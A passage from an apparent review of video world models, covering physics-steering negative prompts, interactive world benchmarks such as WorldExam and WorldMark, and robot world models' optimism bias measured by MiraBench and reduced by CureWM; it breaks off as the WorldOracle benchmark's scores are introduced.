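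This raised the score of the open model Wan2.1-14B from 0.40 to 0.50 on PhyGenBench, an automatically scored physics test with 160 prompts. CogVideoX-5B improved only from 0.47 to 0.49, and Wan's physics score on another benchmark, VideoPhy, stayed at 0.35. When Hao and colleagues replaced the targeted negative prompts with simpler ones, Wan still scored 0.47 on PhyGenBench, so most of the improvement didn't depend on describing the exact violation.

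Pathak, Arani and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVid*, apply the idea to short parts of a video. An ordinary prompt applies to the whole clip, so it can't easily place an event at a particular moment. To get around this, *PhysVid* divides a five-second clip into seven chunks and trains the generator to use a separate physical description for each. When the generator makes a new video, each chunk also gets its own negative prompt. The paper reports physics scores about 33% higher than baseline generators on VideoPhy and up to 8% higher on its successor, VideoPhy2. The method combines new training with negative prompts, so these figures don't measure the effect of the negative prompts alone.

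These results show that a description of bad physics can usefully change a generator's predictions, but not that the generator could produce the described event on request. Pushing away from a negative prompt can help even if the prompt only makes the generator predict something vaguely worse, such as jerky motion or objects that change shape. The condensation prompt could improve a video even if the model can't show glass that is wet from the start.

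Hao and colleagues' method would make it easy to check whether a generator can show an impossible event. The generator already starts denoising a second clip from the negative prompt, which describes the violation. Researchers could finish that clip and ask people whether the violation appears. The published tests score only the realistic clip. If a developer applied the method to every prompt, it might make impossible requests harder to fulfil. Given a request for wine that falls upward, the language model could infer what real wine would do and list the requested event as the thing to avoid.

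## Interactive generated worlds steered by camera, keys and words

With an ordinary video generator, a user writes a prompt, such as wine falling upwards, and then can only watch the result. Interactive world models let the user change the condition while the video is running. Someone can walk down a generated street, turn round, make it rain and see how the people on the pavement react. This lets the user explore a series of what-if questions, but it also brings new kinds of failure. The world may respond late or become inconsistent with what it showed earlier.

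### Genie 4 and GWM Worlds 2

Google announced its Genie 4 model in October 2026. The user starts with a written description or a picture, moves around with keyboard and mouse, and types prompts to change the weather, add a character or cause an event. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3, but Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives the limit as about a minute of continuous interaction. The two figures may measure different things, or the lower one may apply to the version that subscribers got on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

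Genie 4 works with Google's Gemini models. According to Gangwar, Gemini 3.8 Flash splits a complex prompt into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it, and revises the steps if the user changes something. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and passes the steps to Genie as captions. Guiding the scene step by step should help with events late in a video, which a single prompt handles badly, but it also makes the video harder to use as a prediction. If a user asks for a robot that fills a lab plate with a pipette, and Gemini keeps the scene on course towards a full plate, the plan's success in the video is weak evidence about whether a real robot would spill the liquid.

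Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift, especially in long sessions, after several complex prompts or when the user moves around. Its example prompts also suggest that stating a condition once doesn't always work. One specifies exactly two axolotls, repeats the number later, and ends with instructions not to mix species or add legs.

NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes typed events in the previous version as a way to "model counterfactuals". To do that, the user would need two runs that differ only in the typed event. A single session in which it starts to rain has no dry version for comparison, and two separate sessions could also differ by chance.

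Runway's GWM Worlds 2, from September 2026, takes text actions and continuous camera motion as input. Its prompt format, described in *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), separates what persists from what changes. The persistent part contains a first frame and a description of the scene, the characters and the "laws", such as normal gravity. The changing part is a timeline of text actions, each with a start time, an end time and the character or scene it applies to. In one example, a street sweeper gives directions to a woman in a green trench coat, and each spoken line has its own place on the timeline.

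The timeline lets users specify when an event should happen. Users could also write a law that reverses gravity, but the results for impossible prompts suggest the model might not follow it.

Runway first trained a version of the model that generates all the frames of a clip together, so early frames can depend on later ones. A live world can't work this way because the user hasn't chosen the later actions yet. Runway therefore trained the model further to generate video in order. Sessions now have no preset length, though the world may not stay consistent throughout a long one.

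These descriptions come from the developers or repeat their announcements, and Google notes that it shortened the sequences it shows. The August 2026 versions of the two main independent benchmarks cover neither system.

### The same movement through three kinds of control

*WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on a benchmark of 1,474 cases. Six models take a camera path, seven take key presses and seven take written prompts. To compare them, it translated each movement into the form each model accepts. For example, "forward, then pan right" becomes a list of camera positions, a W followed by a right arrow, or a sentence.

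A program then reconstructs the camera's path from the generated video and compares it with the requested one. The score combines the error in position, e_t, with the error in rotation, e_r, measured in degrees:

S = 100 · √[(1 − e_t/0.5) · (1 − e_r/15)]

A negative bracket counts as zero. A video with a position error of 0.1 and a rotation error of 7.5° scores 63. A video with a rotation error of 15° scores zero, even if it has no position error.

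The table gives the camera scores for each kind of control. The last column shows how often the camera returned to its starting point when commanded to move away and come back.

| Control | Best score | Average score | Lowest score | Returned to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera path (6 models) | 97.3 | 62.8 | 18.5 | 90% |
| Keys (7 models) | 92.7 | 64.1 | 32.6 | 56% |
| Words (7 models) | 63.3 | 51.7 | 40.8 | 42% |

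Only some camera-driven models excel at camera control, although Yang and colleagues draw that conclusion about camera-driven models in general. Four of the six rebuild the scene in 3D and redraw it from the new viewpoint, and they score between 56 and 97. The other two turn the camera path into learned features and score 39 and 18. A precise command therefore doesn't guarantee precise control if the network has to learn what the command means.

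Models that take a camera path have to match it exactly, while those steered by keys or words only have to move steadily in the right direction, because a key press doesn't specify a distance. The word-driven models do worst even by this looser standard, so their weakness is probably real. But the low scores are imprecise. Repeating the analysis with another reconstruction program cut Veo 3.1's score from 40.8 to 21.3, but barely changed the score of NeoVerse, the best camera-driven model.

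### Consequences that the command leaves out

WorldExam also tests whether the world reacts sensibly to a command. For example, if the command is to walk forward and the picture shows stairs in the way, the model has to infer that the character will climb them. In other cases, a loose object should move when a character bumps into it, or a bystander should step aside. This is close to what an oracle has to do, since the user specifies an action and wants to know the result.

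Only two of the key-driven models, WorldPlay and LingBot-World, could reliably move a visible character. The table compares them with four of the seven word-driven models. For terrain, a program checks whether the character's height changes with the ground, and a clip scores zero if the character didn't follow the command. GPT-5.5 scores the last three columns against a checklist written for each case.

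| Model | Control | Moves as told | Adapts to terrain | Objects react | People react | Physical process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPlay | keys | 49.8 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 26.9 |
| LingBot-World | keys | 55.5 | 24.3 | 25.9 | 60.4 | 33.4 |
| Veo 3.1 | words | 37.3 | 44.7 | 76.0 | 85.1 | 61.8 |
| Vidu Q3 | words | 27.7 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 61.2 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | words | 36.5 | 61.6 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 63.8 |
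| Kling 2.5 | words | 28.4 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 66.8 | 32.0 |

The key-driven models moved the character more accurately, but the surroundings often didn't react. Common failures across the benchmark included objects that didn't move when touched and characters who walked through other people. Most word-driven models made the surroundings react better but were worse at moving the character as instructed. An oracle needs both abilities, because a realistic reaction to the wrong movement doesn't show what would happen after the movement the user asked for.

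We can't yet conclude that words produce more responsive worlds than keys do. The word-driven models all run on their developers' servers, and some rewrite the user's prompt before generating. If the rewritten prompt adds "he climbs the stairs", the model no longer has to infer the climb. Yang and colleagues accept that rewriting may have helped. Kling 2.5 also takes words, but it did about as badly as the key-driven models on objects and physical processes.

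The judge's scores agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.86 overall and 0.70 for reactions by other characters). But the people scored the same ten frames from each clip as the judge, so this comparison can't reveal events between frames that both missed. The checklists also give partial credit, so a score of 76 doesn't mean 76% of the clips were right.

### How quickly the world responds

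*WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether a model drifts sideways, reacts late or stops halfway, which a path error can't distinguish. It tests ten models with the same starting pictures and the same commands, translated for each model. The commands are to move forwards, backwards, left or right, or to turn left or right. Each run lasts 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and the command changes during the longer runs.

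A program measures delay as the time τ the video takes to reach half the model's usual speed after a new command. The score is 1 − τ/L, where L is the length of that part of the run. For a 20-second part, a score of 96 out of 100 corresponds to a delay of 0.8 seconds, and a score of 41 to about 12 seconds. A part in which the motion never gets going scores zero, so a low average can also mean that the model often failed to respond.

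The table shows five of the models in realistic scenes seen from a first-person view.

| Model | Moves the right way | Turns the right way | Responds quickly (moving) | Picture quality | Consistent geometry | Same view on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlayaWorld | 78.7 | 92.3 | 75.5 | 85.9 | 75.8 | 93.4 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 98.2 | 85.4 | 90.6 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 93.3 |
| DreamX-World | 96.9 | 76.6 | 96.1 | 71.2 | 34.0 | 79.9 |
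| HY-GameCraft 1.0 | 89.1 | 2.7 | 91.0 | 64.6 | 36.5 | 74.2 |
| Yume 1.5 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 40.7 | 87.2 | 55.3 | 81.0 |

HY-GameCraft moves well on command but barely turns. A single average score would make its control of both look mediocre. The poor turning could come from how the researchers translated the commands for this model, but WorldExam, which made its own translations, also found larger rotation errors in it than in any other model.

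Yume had the best picture quality and the slowest response. Across the ten models, picture quality and response speed had a strong negative correlation (−0.82). But the sample is small, and Lyra had both good picture quality and a quick response, so developers don't necessarily have to choose between the two. Rankings also vary between tests. Yume came last for movement in this test but third among the seven key-driven models in WorldExam's camera test. Xu and colleagues used faster, compressed versions of the models, which might explain part of the difference.

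Unusual visual styles had little effect on control. When the scenes looked like paintings or Minecraft instead of photographs, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points for moving and 4.2 for turning, and the score for consistent geometry fell by 7.4. WorldMark mostly leaves out unusual commands. A vision-language model chose command sequences that suited each picture, so that none required walking through a wall. This is fair to the models, but someone using a model as an oracle may want to know what happens when a person walks into a wall.

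### Forgetting and drift

An interactive video model conditions each new frame partly on earlier ones. A model can take in only a limited number of frames, and Xu and colleagues say that a 60-second run exceeds this limit for most models. If a street is no longer in the available frames when the user turns back to it, the model has to generate it again from its prior. The same could happen to a cup that the user placed on a table two minutes ago. The user then loses control as well, because their earlier choices stop affecting the prediction.

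Small errors can also build up while every frame still looks like the one before, so a viewer who watches only a few seconds might not notice them. DreamX-World scored 93.3 for consistency between neighbouring frames but only 34.0 for consistent geometry over the whole run.

MIND, an earlier benchmark with 250 cases, tests memory by returning to a place already seen. WorldExam does the same with round trips, comparing the view on return with the starting picture. A model can fail because the camera doesn't get back or because the scene has changed, and the combined score doesn't distinguish these failures. The researchers also supplied the starting picture, so the test doesn't show whether a model can reproduce places it generated itself.

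WorldMark compares views from the outward and return journeys, including views that the model made up. It matches frames by how much the picture has moved, because a model might turn away in three seconds and take six to turn back, and frames matched by time would then show different directions. The ten models scored between 72 and 93 in realistic first-person scenes. These scores measure how similar the views are, not the percentage of places remembered, and the test skips journeys in which the model didn't turn properly.

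WorldExam limited most of its key-driven models to between 100 and 200 frames so that drift in long videos wouldn't lower their scores. At 24 frames per second, that is about four to eight seconds, far shorter than a session with Genie 4. The scores probably overstate how reliable the answer would be if a user asked a question after a minute of exploring.

### Measuring whether the action makes a difference

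Both benchmarks mainly judge camera and character movement by reconstructing a path or measuring motion in the picture. *OnlyAct* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two measures that are more direct.

The first, called Follow, uses a classifier trained to recognise actions from their effect on the picture. The classifier is given a generated frame and predicts which action the user commanded. If the command had no effect on the frame, the classifier does no better than chance.

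The second, called Control, compares the generated frame with the real one. The researchers generate the frame with the right action and again with other actions, then measure how close each version is to the real frame. They use PSNR, a measure of similarity in decibels that rises as the squared pixel error (MSE) falls. For a single frame, the difference is

Control = PSNR(right action) − PSNR(other action) = 10 · log₁₀(MSE_other / MSE_right)

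If the error is 0.010 with the right action and 0.020 with another, Control is 3 decibels. If the action has no effect, Control is zero, even if PSNR is high. Control also depends on the scene. A perfectly controlled model will score low if different actions barely change the next frame.

Li and colleagues applied these measures to world models that differ in how they represent actions. Most video has no record of the actions behind it, so an encoder first turns each pair of frames into a code, a list of numbers that represents the action. The world model learns to respond to these codes, and a small set of labelled examples then connects them to real commands. The table shows Follow scores for three encoders. For the first three environments, the score is the share of commands the classifier recognised, and random guessing would give 0.333. For driving, it is the correlation between commanded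 and generated forward motion, and random motion would give zero.

| Source of the action codes | DMLab (game-like maze) | Minecraft | Habitat (indoor navigation) | nuScenes (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaWorld | 0.508 | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.628 |
| DreamDojo | 0.863 | 0.787 | 0.749 | 0.722 |
| OnlyAct | 0.901 | 0.821 | 0.767 | 0.928 |
| Real frames | 0.997 | 0.900 | 0.787 | not applicable |

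In Habitat, the classifier recognises only 79% of actions even in real frames, so OnlyAct's 77% is close to the highest score one could expect.

The driving results show that image quality is a poor substitute for these measures. The three models' PSNR differed by only 0.01 decibels, but their Follow scores ranged from 0.628 to 0.928. But like other tests of action following, Follow doesn't check the rest of the scene, such as the other cars.

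### When different motions have similar codes

A world model has trouble distinguishing two commands if their codes are nearly the same. This follows from how a network responds to its input. If f is the prediction and a and b are the codes for two commands, then

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K · |a − b|

where K is the network's greatest sensitivity to a change in the code. If the codes are very close, the predictions have to be close too, unless the network is extremely sensitive. Diffusion models also have to detect the difference while they are removing noise. *From Generation to Simulation* gives the example of moving forward by 1.0 or 1.1 metres, which a model can confuse because the two commands look almost the same to it.

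*DisCo* (2026) deals with this by using a fixed set of discrete camera commands instead of a continuous path. Each command can then have its own code, far from the others. For example, if the codes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, any two are about 1.41 apart, however similar the motions are. The paper argues that better-separated codes make the world model easier to control.

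Without training to prevent it, a continuous code for a motion can depend too much on the scene, so that a robot arm moving left in a kitchen has nearly the same code as one moving right in that kitchen. In OnlyAct, Li and colleagues trained their encoder to bring the codes for one motion in different scenes closer together, and to push apart the codes for different motions in one scene. If a code contains details of the next frame, the world model can also copy them during training without learning what the action does. Removing the scene from the code prevents this.

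Discrete commands lose the values in between, a criticism Li and colleagues make of earlier methods that compress actions into a limited set of codes. The loss may not matter for walking down a street, but a robot's gripper can miss a cup by two centimetres, and a model whose smallest step is five centimetres can't represent that miss. Continuous commands can work very well. NeoVerse, which takes a continuous camera path, had the best camera score in WorldExam. It uses the path to redraw a 3D scene, so it doesn't have to learn the meaning of every movement from examples. This works for a camera because moving it changes only the view, but geometry alone can't predict whether a cup will slip.

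## Robot world models given actions that should fail

Developers can compare two robot control programs by running both in a world model instead of on real robots. The comparison is useful only if the worse program also fails more often in the predicted videos. The model therefore has to predict from a list of motor commands when a cup will slip or a hand will close on empty air.

Robot datasets contain few failures. People record demonstrations to teach robots how to do a task, so most recordings show success, and developers often filter out the rest. A model trained on such data can become so biased toward success that it predicts success even when the commands should lead to failure, as in the worked example of the cup and the gripper. This optimism bias can make a clumsy control program look as good as a careful one when both are tested in the model.

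### Six ways to spoil a successful action

*MiraBench*, published in May 2026, tests robot world models at three levels. The physics level checks whether the object in the robot's hand keeps its shape, colour and identity, and whether falling or sliding objects accelerate as they should. The action-following level checks, among other things, whether the video shows the robot completing its task when the commands are good. The optimism level keeps the same starting picture but changes a successful action so that it should fail.

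The table shows the six changes as applied to the joint commands of GR-1, a humanoid robot. The percentages show when in the action each change applies.

| Change | What happens to the commands | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | left-hand commands halved from 40% onwards | object slips |
| Early release | left-hand commands cut to 2% of their value from 40% to 80% | object drops on the way |
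| Carry slip | left-hand commands run a quarter of the clip early | hand opens before the arm arrives |
| Shaking | three back-and-forth swings added to both arms from 25% to 70% | no stable grasp |
| Tilted wrist | wrist joints turned by 0.8 radians (46°) from 15% to 85% | hand meets the object at a bad angle |
| Overshoot | left-arm commands 30% larger from 10% to 75% | hand misses the object |

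Every task gets the weak grip, the early release and one of the other four. The benchmark defines optimism bias as

OB = E[ Y(v̂) | Y(v*) = 0 ]

Here v̂ is the video the model predicts for the spoiled action, v* is what would really happen, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The bias is the share of failing actions that the model shows succeeding. If 30 of 39 clips show success, the bias is 77%. The benchmark reports the other 23% as resistance to the bias, so a higher score is better.

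### More training on successes, less resistance

The main results cover 12 model configurations. The versions of DreamDojo and Cosmos marked GR1 had further training on demonstrations by that robot.

| Model | Condition | Object consistency | Physical rules | Task completion | Resistance to optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | commands | 21.3 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | commands | 43.3 | 25.5 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
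| DreamDojo 14B | commands | 38.7 | 7.8 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | commands | 53.0 | 22.7 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | commands | 30.5 | 17.0 | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | commands | 30.3 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | text | 10.3 | 10.9 | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | text | 51.7 | 18.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | text | 65.2 | 10.6 | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | text | 92.0 | 12.7 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
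| WanX | text | 77.2 | 10.3 | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 85.7 | 14.6 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Training on successful demonstrations raised the task completion of the two-billion-parameter DreamDojo from 14 to 92, but its resistance to the bias fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. A developer who tested the model only with good commands would see only the large improvement. Making the model seven times larger didn't help, since both 14-billion-parameter versions scored 12.8% on resistance. These percentages suggest that each model was tested on about 39 spoiled actions. If so, DreamDojo 2B resisted the bias in about ten fewer clips after the extra training, while the two sizes of Cosmos-GR1 differ by only about one clip.

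The score doesn't quite match the formula. A judge model compares seven late frames of the spoiled clip with the same frames of the ordinary clip and checks whether the object is in the same place or state. If most of the answers are "same", the clip counts as optimistic. DreamDojo 14B completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, so it is unlikely to have shown success in 87% of the spoiled ones. The object probably stayed where it was in both clips in many cases. The low score is therefore good evidence that the model barely reacted to the changed commands, but weaker evidence that it predicted success.

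A model can also appear resistant because its video is poor. Wan 2.1 has by far the best score, 87.2, but in one example its ordinary clip already failed completely, so there was no success to carry over to the spoiled clip. If a model's videos are unsteady, two clips may also differ for reasons unrelated to the commands. DreamDojo 2B rarely completed a task before its extra training, so unsteady video may account for some of its original score of 48.7. In that case, the fall to 23.1 could overstate how much resistance the model lost.

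The judge is also less reliable for some models than for others. It agreed with people on 88% of clips overall, but for Happy Horse it flagged only a third of the clips that people had called optimistic, so that model's score of 56.4 is probably too high.

### Motor commands and text in the same model

Most text-driven models showed less of the bias than the command-driven ones, but the two groups also differ in size, training data and developer. Cosmos-GR1 14B allows a closer comparison because it accepts both kinds of condition. It scored 15.4 with motor commands and 30.8 with text, or roughly 6 and 12 clips out of 39.

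Text makes the task easier because it can state the failure outright. When the robot releases the apple early, the command-driven model receives finger positions close to zero and has to infer that the apple will fall. The text-driven model receives a description of the robot letting go of the apple before reaching the crate, and only has to show that. Its better score therefore doesn't show that text helps a model work out the consequences of an action.

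Some of the prompts have the opposite problem and describe the robot succeeding. The prompt for a tilted wrist has the robot grasp the apple awkwardly and then move it "to place it into the bottom shelf". The prompt for overshoot has the hand correct its position and grasp the object. If a model followed these prompts, the benchmark would count the resulting success as optimism.

Video quality also differs between the two conditions. In a separate check for objects that blur, deform or vanish, Cosmos-GR1 14B scored 96 with commands and 56 with text. When objects change shape by themselves, a spoiled clip can more easily look different from the ordinary one. Because of these differences and the small number of clips, the comparison can't show which kind of condition controls the model better. A fairer test would describe only the motion in words, for example that the fingers open after two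 seconds, and leave the model to predict what happens to the apple.

### Why one action per situation isn't enough

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a simple mathematical reason why a model can fit its training data without learning what actions do. Let x be a situation, such as a picture of a table, and let a be the action that follows. Suppose the data contain only one action for each situation, so that a = π(x) for some rule π. Now take any model f(x, a) that predicts the outcome from both, and define

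h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The new model h does not use the action it is given, but it makes the same prediction as f for every example in the data, so the two models have the same training error.

Suppose that in every demonstration the arm reaches towards the cup, whether it is on the left or the right, and picks it up. A model could learn that the cup rises when the hand gets to it, or that cups in such pictures always rise. Both explanations fit the demonstrations equally well, but only the first gives the right answer when someone commands the arm to reach the wrong way.

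This argument (Proposition 1) shows that a model can ignore actions and still fit the data, but not that trained networks do so. A network might learn about a missed grasp from similar situations in which the arm moved differently, and real demonstrators don't always choose the same action in the same situation.

Pairs of examples with the same situation but different outcomes remove the ambiguity. Suppose one action lifts the cup and another drops it. A model that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is 50%, which gives a total loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, for the pair under the usual logarithmic loss. A model that uses the action and gives the lift a 90% probability of success and the drop 10% has a total loss of only about 0.21, so training now favors using the action.

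Released models seem to make little use of actions when they predict success. Xu and colleagues took 40 recorded episodes of a two-armed robot and froze the actions, reversed their order or opened both grippers. The model's estimate of success, called its value, changed by less than 0.01. They didn't run the altered actions, but actions in reverse order would rarely complete a task.

The argument also suggests that a model could learn to move the robot's hand correctly without learning what happens to the object. Demonstrations contain many different hand movements, but nearly all end with the object in the hand. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five released models on simulated grasps. They spoiled many of the grasps by shifting or turning the hand or changing when it closed. They then tracked points on the hand and the object and compared the predicted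 positions with the simulator's. Their baseline repeated the first frame, so nothing moved.

Cosmos3 Nano's error was 38% below that of the motionless copy for the gripper, but only 3% below it for the object. The best of the five models reduced the object error by 10.4%, and two, DreamDojo and LingBot-VA, did worse than the copy. Those two were no better than the copy on the gripper either, so they may simply have been unfamiliar with this robot.

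### Making failures and checking that they fail

CureWM, the method that Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, adds the missing pairs to the training data. It has four steps:

1. Take a successful demonstration and find when the robot approaches, grasps, carries and places the object.
2. Keep the actions up to a chosen moment and spoil the rest, using MiraBench's six kinds of change at several strengths.
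3. Run each altered action list in a simulator or on a real robot, and record the video and the outcome.
4. Train the released model further on the failures, on the altered actions that still succeeded and on its original data.

The model's architecture and training objective stay the same. The training data includes a kind of change only if making that change stronger never lowers its overall failure rate.

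The altered action lists had to be run to find out which ones failed. In tests on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. Half of the early releases failed, but only 12 of the 280 carry slips did. On a physical arm with the changes at full strength, the weak grip, early release and carry slip failed every time, while the tilted wrist succeeded in all ten attempts.

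These results raise a problem for *MiraBench*, which assumes that its spoiled actions always fail. Unlike the WorldOracle benchmark, it doesn't compare predictions with real executions. If some of the spoiled actions would succeed, a model that correctly predicts success loses points for optimism. The LIBERO figures can't show how many of MiraBench's cases this affects, because the robots, the tasks and how strongly the actions are spoiled all differ.

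### Results on simulated tasks

Xu and colleagues tested CureWM on Cosmos Policy, a model that chooses a robot's actions and predicts future pictures and a value. They called a prediction optimistic if the predicted value was above 0.5 but the action failed when they ran it. As a baseline, they trained the same model for the same number of steps on its official data alone.

On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline predicted success for 80% of the failing actions and CureWM for 30%. The 30% comes from the best of four CureWM training runs. The other three gave 38%, 41% and 43%, and the average of all four is 38%.

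A better test is whether the model's values separate successes from failures. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The baseline scored 0.495, so its values predicted which altered actions would fail no better than guessing. CureWM scored 0.743.

The model could have raised this score just by learning that some kinds of change fail more often than others. Xu and colleagues tested for this by comparing successes and failures that had the same kind of change at the same strength. The average AUROC still rose, from 0.537 to 0.714, but nearly all the improvement came from weak grips, early releases and tilted wrists. For shaking, the score stayed at about 0.5. For tilted wrists, CureWM also classified 68% of the real successes as failures, up from 35%.

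Most of the demonstrations behind the test were also in the official training data, which made the test easier. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations that the model had not been trained on. Optimism fell from 28% to 11% on those 53 failures, but they came from just three demonstrations.

The predicted pictures improved much less than the values. On 231 of the failures, optimism in the values fell from 73% to 28%. Xu and colleagues also checked whether the final predicted picture was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure, and by that measure optimism fell only from 56% to 45%. The value can therefore be low while the video still looks like a success, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the videos.

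### Why low optimism proves little

A model that predicts failure for every action has no optimism bias, but it is useless for choosing between actions. The results on the four LIBERO task sets show how close a real model can come to predicting failure every time. CureWM's constructed failure examples came only from LIBERO-Goal, so the other three sets also test whether the improvement transfers to new tasks. Each cell gives the baseline's result first, then CureWM's.

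| Task set | Failures called successes (optimism) | Successes called failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

On LIBERO-10, both models had an optimism of only 2.5%, but they also misclassified 99% of the real successes as failures. Their AUROC was no better than chance, so the low optimism is not evidence that they could tell success from failure.

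The way the model learns its values may be part of the explanation. The training target for a success shrinks by 1% for each remaining step, so a success more than 68 steps away has a target below 0.5. On a long task, a model could then give a low value to an action it predicts will succeed. Changing the threshold would fix this but wouldn't raise the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Xu and colleagues also deliberately produced false progress by labelling all the altered actions in the training data as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model's optimism on the training failures was 10%, lower than CureWM's 17%. But it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147, so it had mostly become more pessimistic about all actions. *MiraBench*'s optimism level has no matching check on successful actions, because it tests only actions that should fail.

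### Results on a physical arm

For the hardware test, Xu and colleagues used Ctrl-World, which predicts video, and a Franka robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. They made 140 altered runs from 40 successful demonstrations, and 107 of the altered runs failed. They held back 10 of the demonstrations for testing and later recorded more for a second test.

A prediction for a failing action counted as optimistic if the features of its last frame were closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. After training on successful demonstrations alone, the model was optimistic in 27 of 30 cases. After CureWM training, it was optimistic in 10 of 30, and a second CureWM model was optimistic in 12. In one example, the arm lets go of the cup too early. The CureWM model shows the release, while the model without CureWM training shows the hand still holding the cup.

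The distance measure overstates how often the models wrongly predict success. Three people watched the predictions for 15 of the failing actions without knowing which model had made each clip. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of the clips from the model before repair, compared with the measure's count of 13. They saw success in none of CureWM's clips, compared with the measure's count of 6. They also recognised all five of CureWM's clips of successful actions as successes, so the model hadn't just learned to predict failure.

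CureWM was trained on 145 recordings, compared with 31 for the model trained only on successes, so part of the gain could come from more varied data. Adding the 24 altered runs that succeeded to the smaller set didn't reduce the number of optimistic predictions, which suggests that the failures were important. But the benefit may not carry over to other objects. Training on cup failures didn't improve predictions for picking up a cube, although training on cube failures did.

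### Which failures teach the most

Developers already have some recordings of robots failing at tasks. The official LIBERO data for Cosmos Policy included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 recordings, yet the released model still made overly optimistic predictions for 79% of the failing actions. Training it on those 300 failures more often lowered this only to 78%.

Xu and colleagues then compared new failures of both kinds. They ran the robot's own control program 8,000 times and chose 140 of the 238 resulting failures. They matched these with 140 CureWM failures from the same tasks, and kept the successful examples and the amount of training the same.

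| Added training data | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Fresh failures of the control program | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| CureWM failures | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures slightly lowered the model's values for both failing and successful actions. CureWM's failures lowered the values of failing actions much more and hardly affected those of successful ones. One would expect this if the model learns most from seeing two actions lead to different results from the same starting point. None of the fresh failures had a matching success that began with the same action, so it was harder to tell what had gone wrong.

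However, the comparison favours CureWM because the test failures came from the same six kinds of change as its training failures. A test on new mistakes by the control program might give a different result. Xu and colleagues don't claim that such failures are useless in general.

Training on failures can also make a robot worse at its tasks if the same network predicts outcomes and chooses actions. On RoboCasa, another set of simulated household tasks, training on failed grasps increased the value gap from 0.017 to 0.067, but the robot then opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Longer training brought successes back up to 26 but halved the gap.

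More varied training data also help models that only predict video. Chen and colleagues trained six models on expert demonstrations and then gave them other valid actions, such as slightly altered movements or an expert's actions from a different starting scene. The error in the gripper's path rose by 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres. Adding such actions to the training data lowered the error over the whole test by 21% to 47%, depending on the model. These figures cover only the gripper.

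Zhao and colleagues also measured object error after training three of their models on simulated grasps, nearly half of which failed. The error fell by about a quarter for Cosmos3 Nano and LingBot-VA but rose by 23% for DreamDojo, even though its gripper error fell. Adding two training signals that focus on the object and its surface brought Cosmos3 Nano's total improvement to 28%. The model improved less on clips related to failures (21%) than on the rest (37%), which include steady holding.

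These tests used the same kind of simulation as the training. On 300 videos of real failed grasps, the improved model's frames matched the recordings slightly better than before, by 0.68 decibels of PSNR. But a copy of the first frame scored only 1.6 decibels lower than the improved model, so the gain is weak evidence that the model correctly predicted how the real objects would move.

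## World models checked against what real robots did

Simulators are a convenient reference for checking predictions, but their physics is approximate, especially for cloth, liquids and slipping objects. A stricter test is to record a real robot, give a world model the first frame and the same commands, and compare the predicted video with the recording. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on seven world models in *WorldOracle*. Many of the recorded attempts fail, so a model strongly biased towards predicting success will often be wrong.

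### The recordings

The benchmark has four tasks, which involve different kinds of objects and have outcomes that are easy to see:

- moving fruit between a table and containers
- hanging towels on a rack or taking them down
- pouring coloured water from one cup into another
- opening and closing drawers.

In 275 of the 335 recorded episodes, a person either controlled a robot remotely or did the task by hand. Of these, 100 use a two-armed AgiBot G2 robot, 75 use another two-armed robot called YAM, and 100 show human hands. Each of the 275 lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts in a row, about 40% of which fail. In the other 60 episodes, which are much shorter, a control program ran the AgiBot robot.

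Duan and colleagues trained the models further on recordings of each robot. For the AgiBot, they collected 1,779 one-minute episodes of the same four tasks, in which about a fifth of the attempts failed or went badly. For YAM, they used a public dataset that is less similar to the test, and for human hands they did no extra training. Scores are therefore comparable only within each group.

### The four scores

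Each score runs from 0 to 100.

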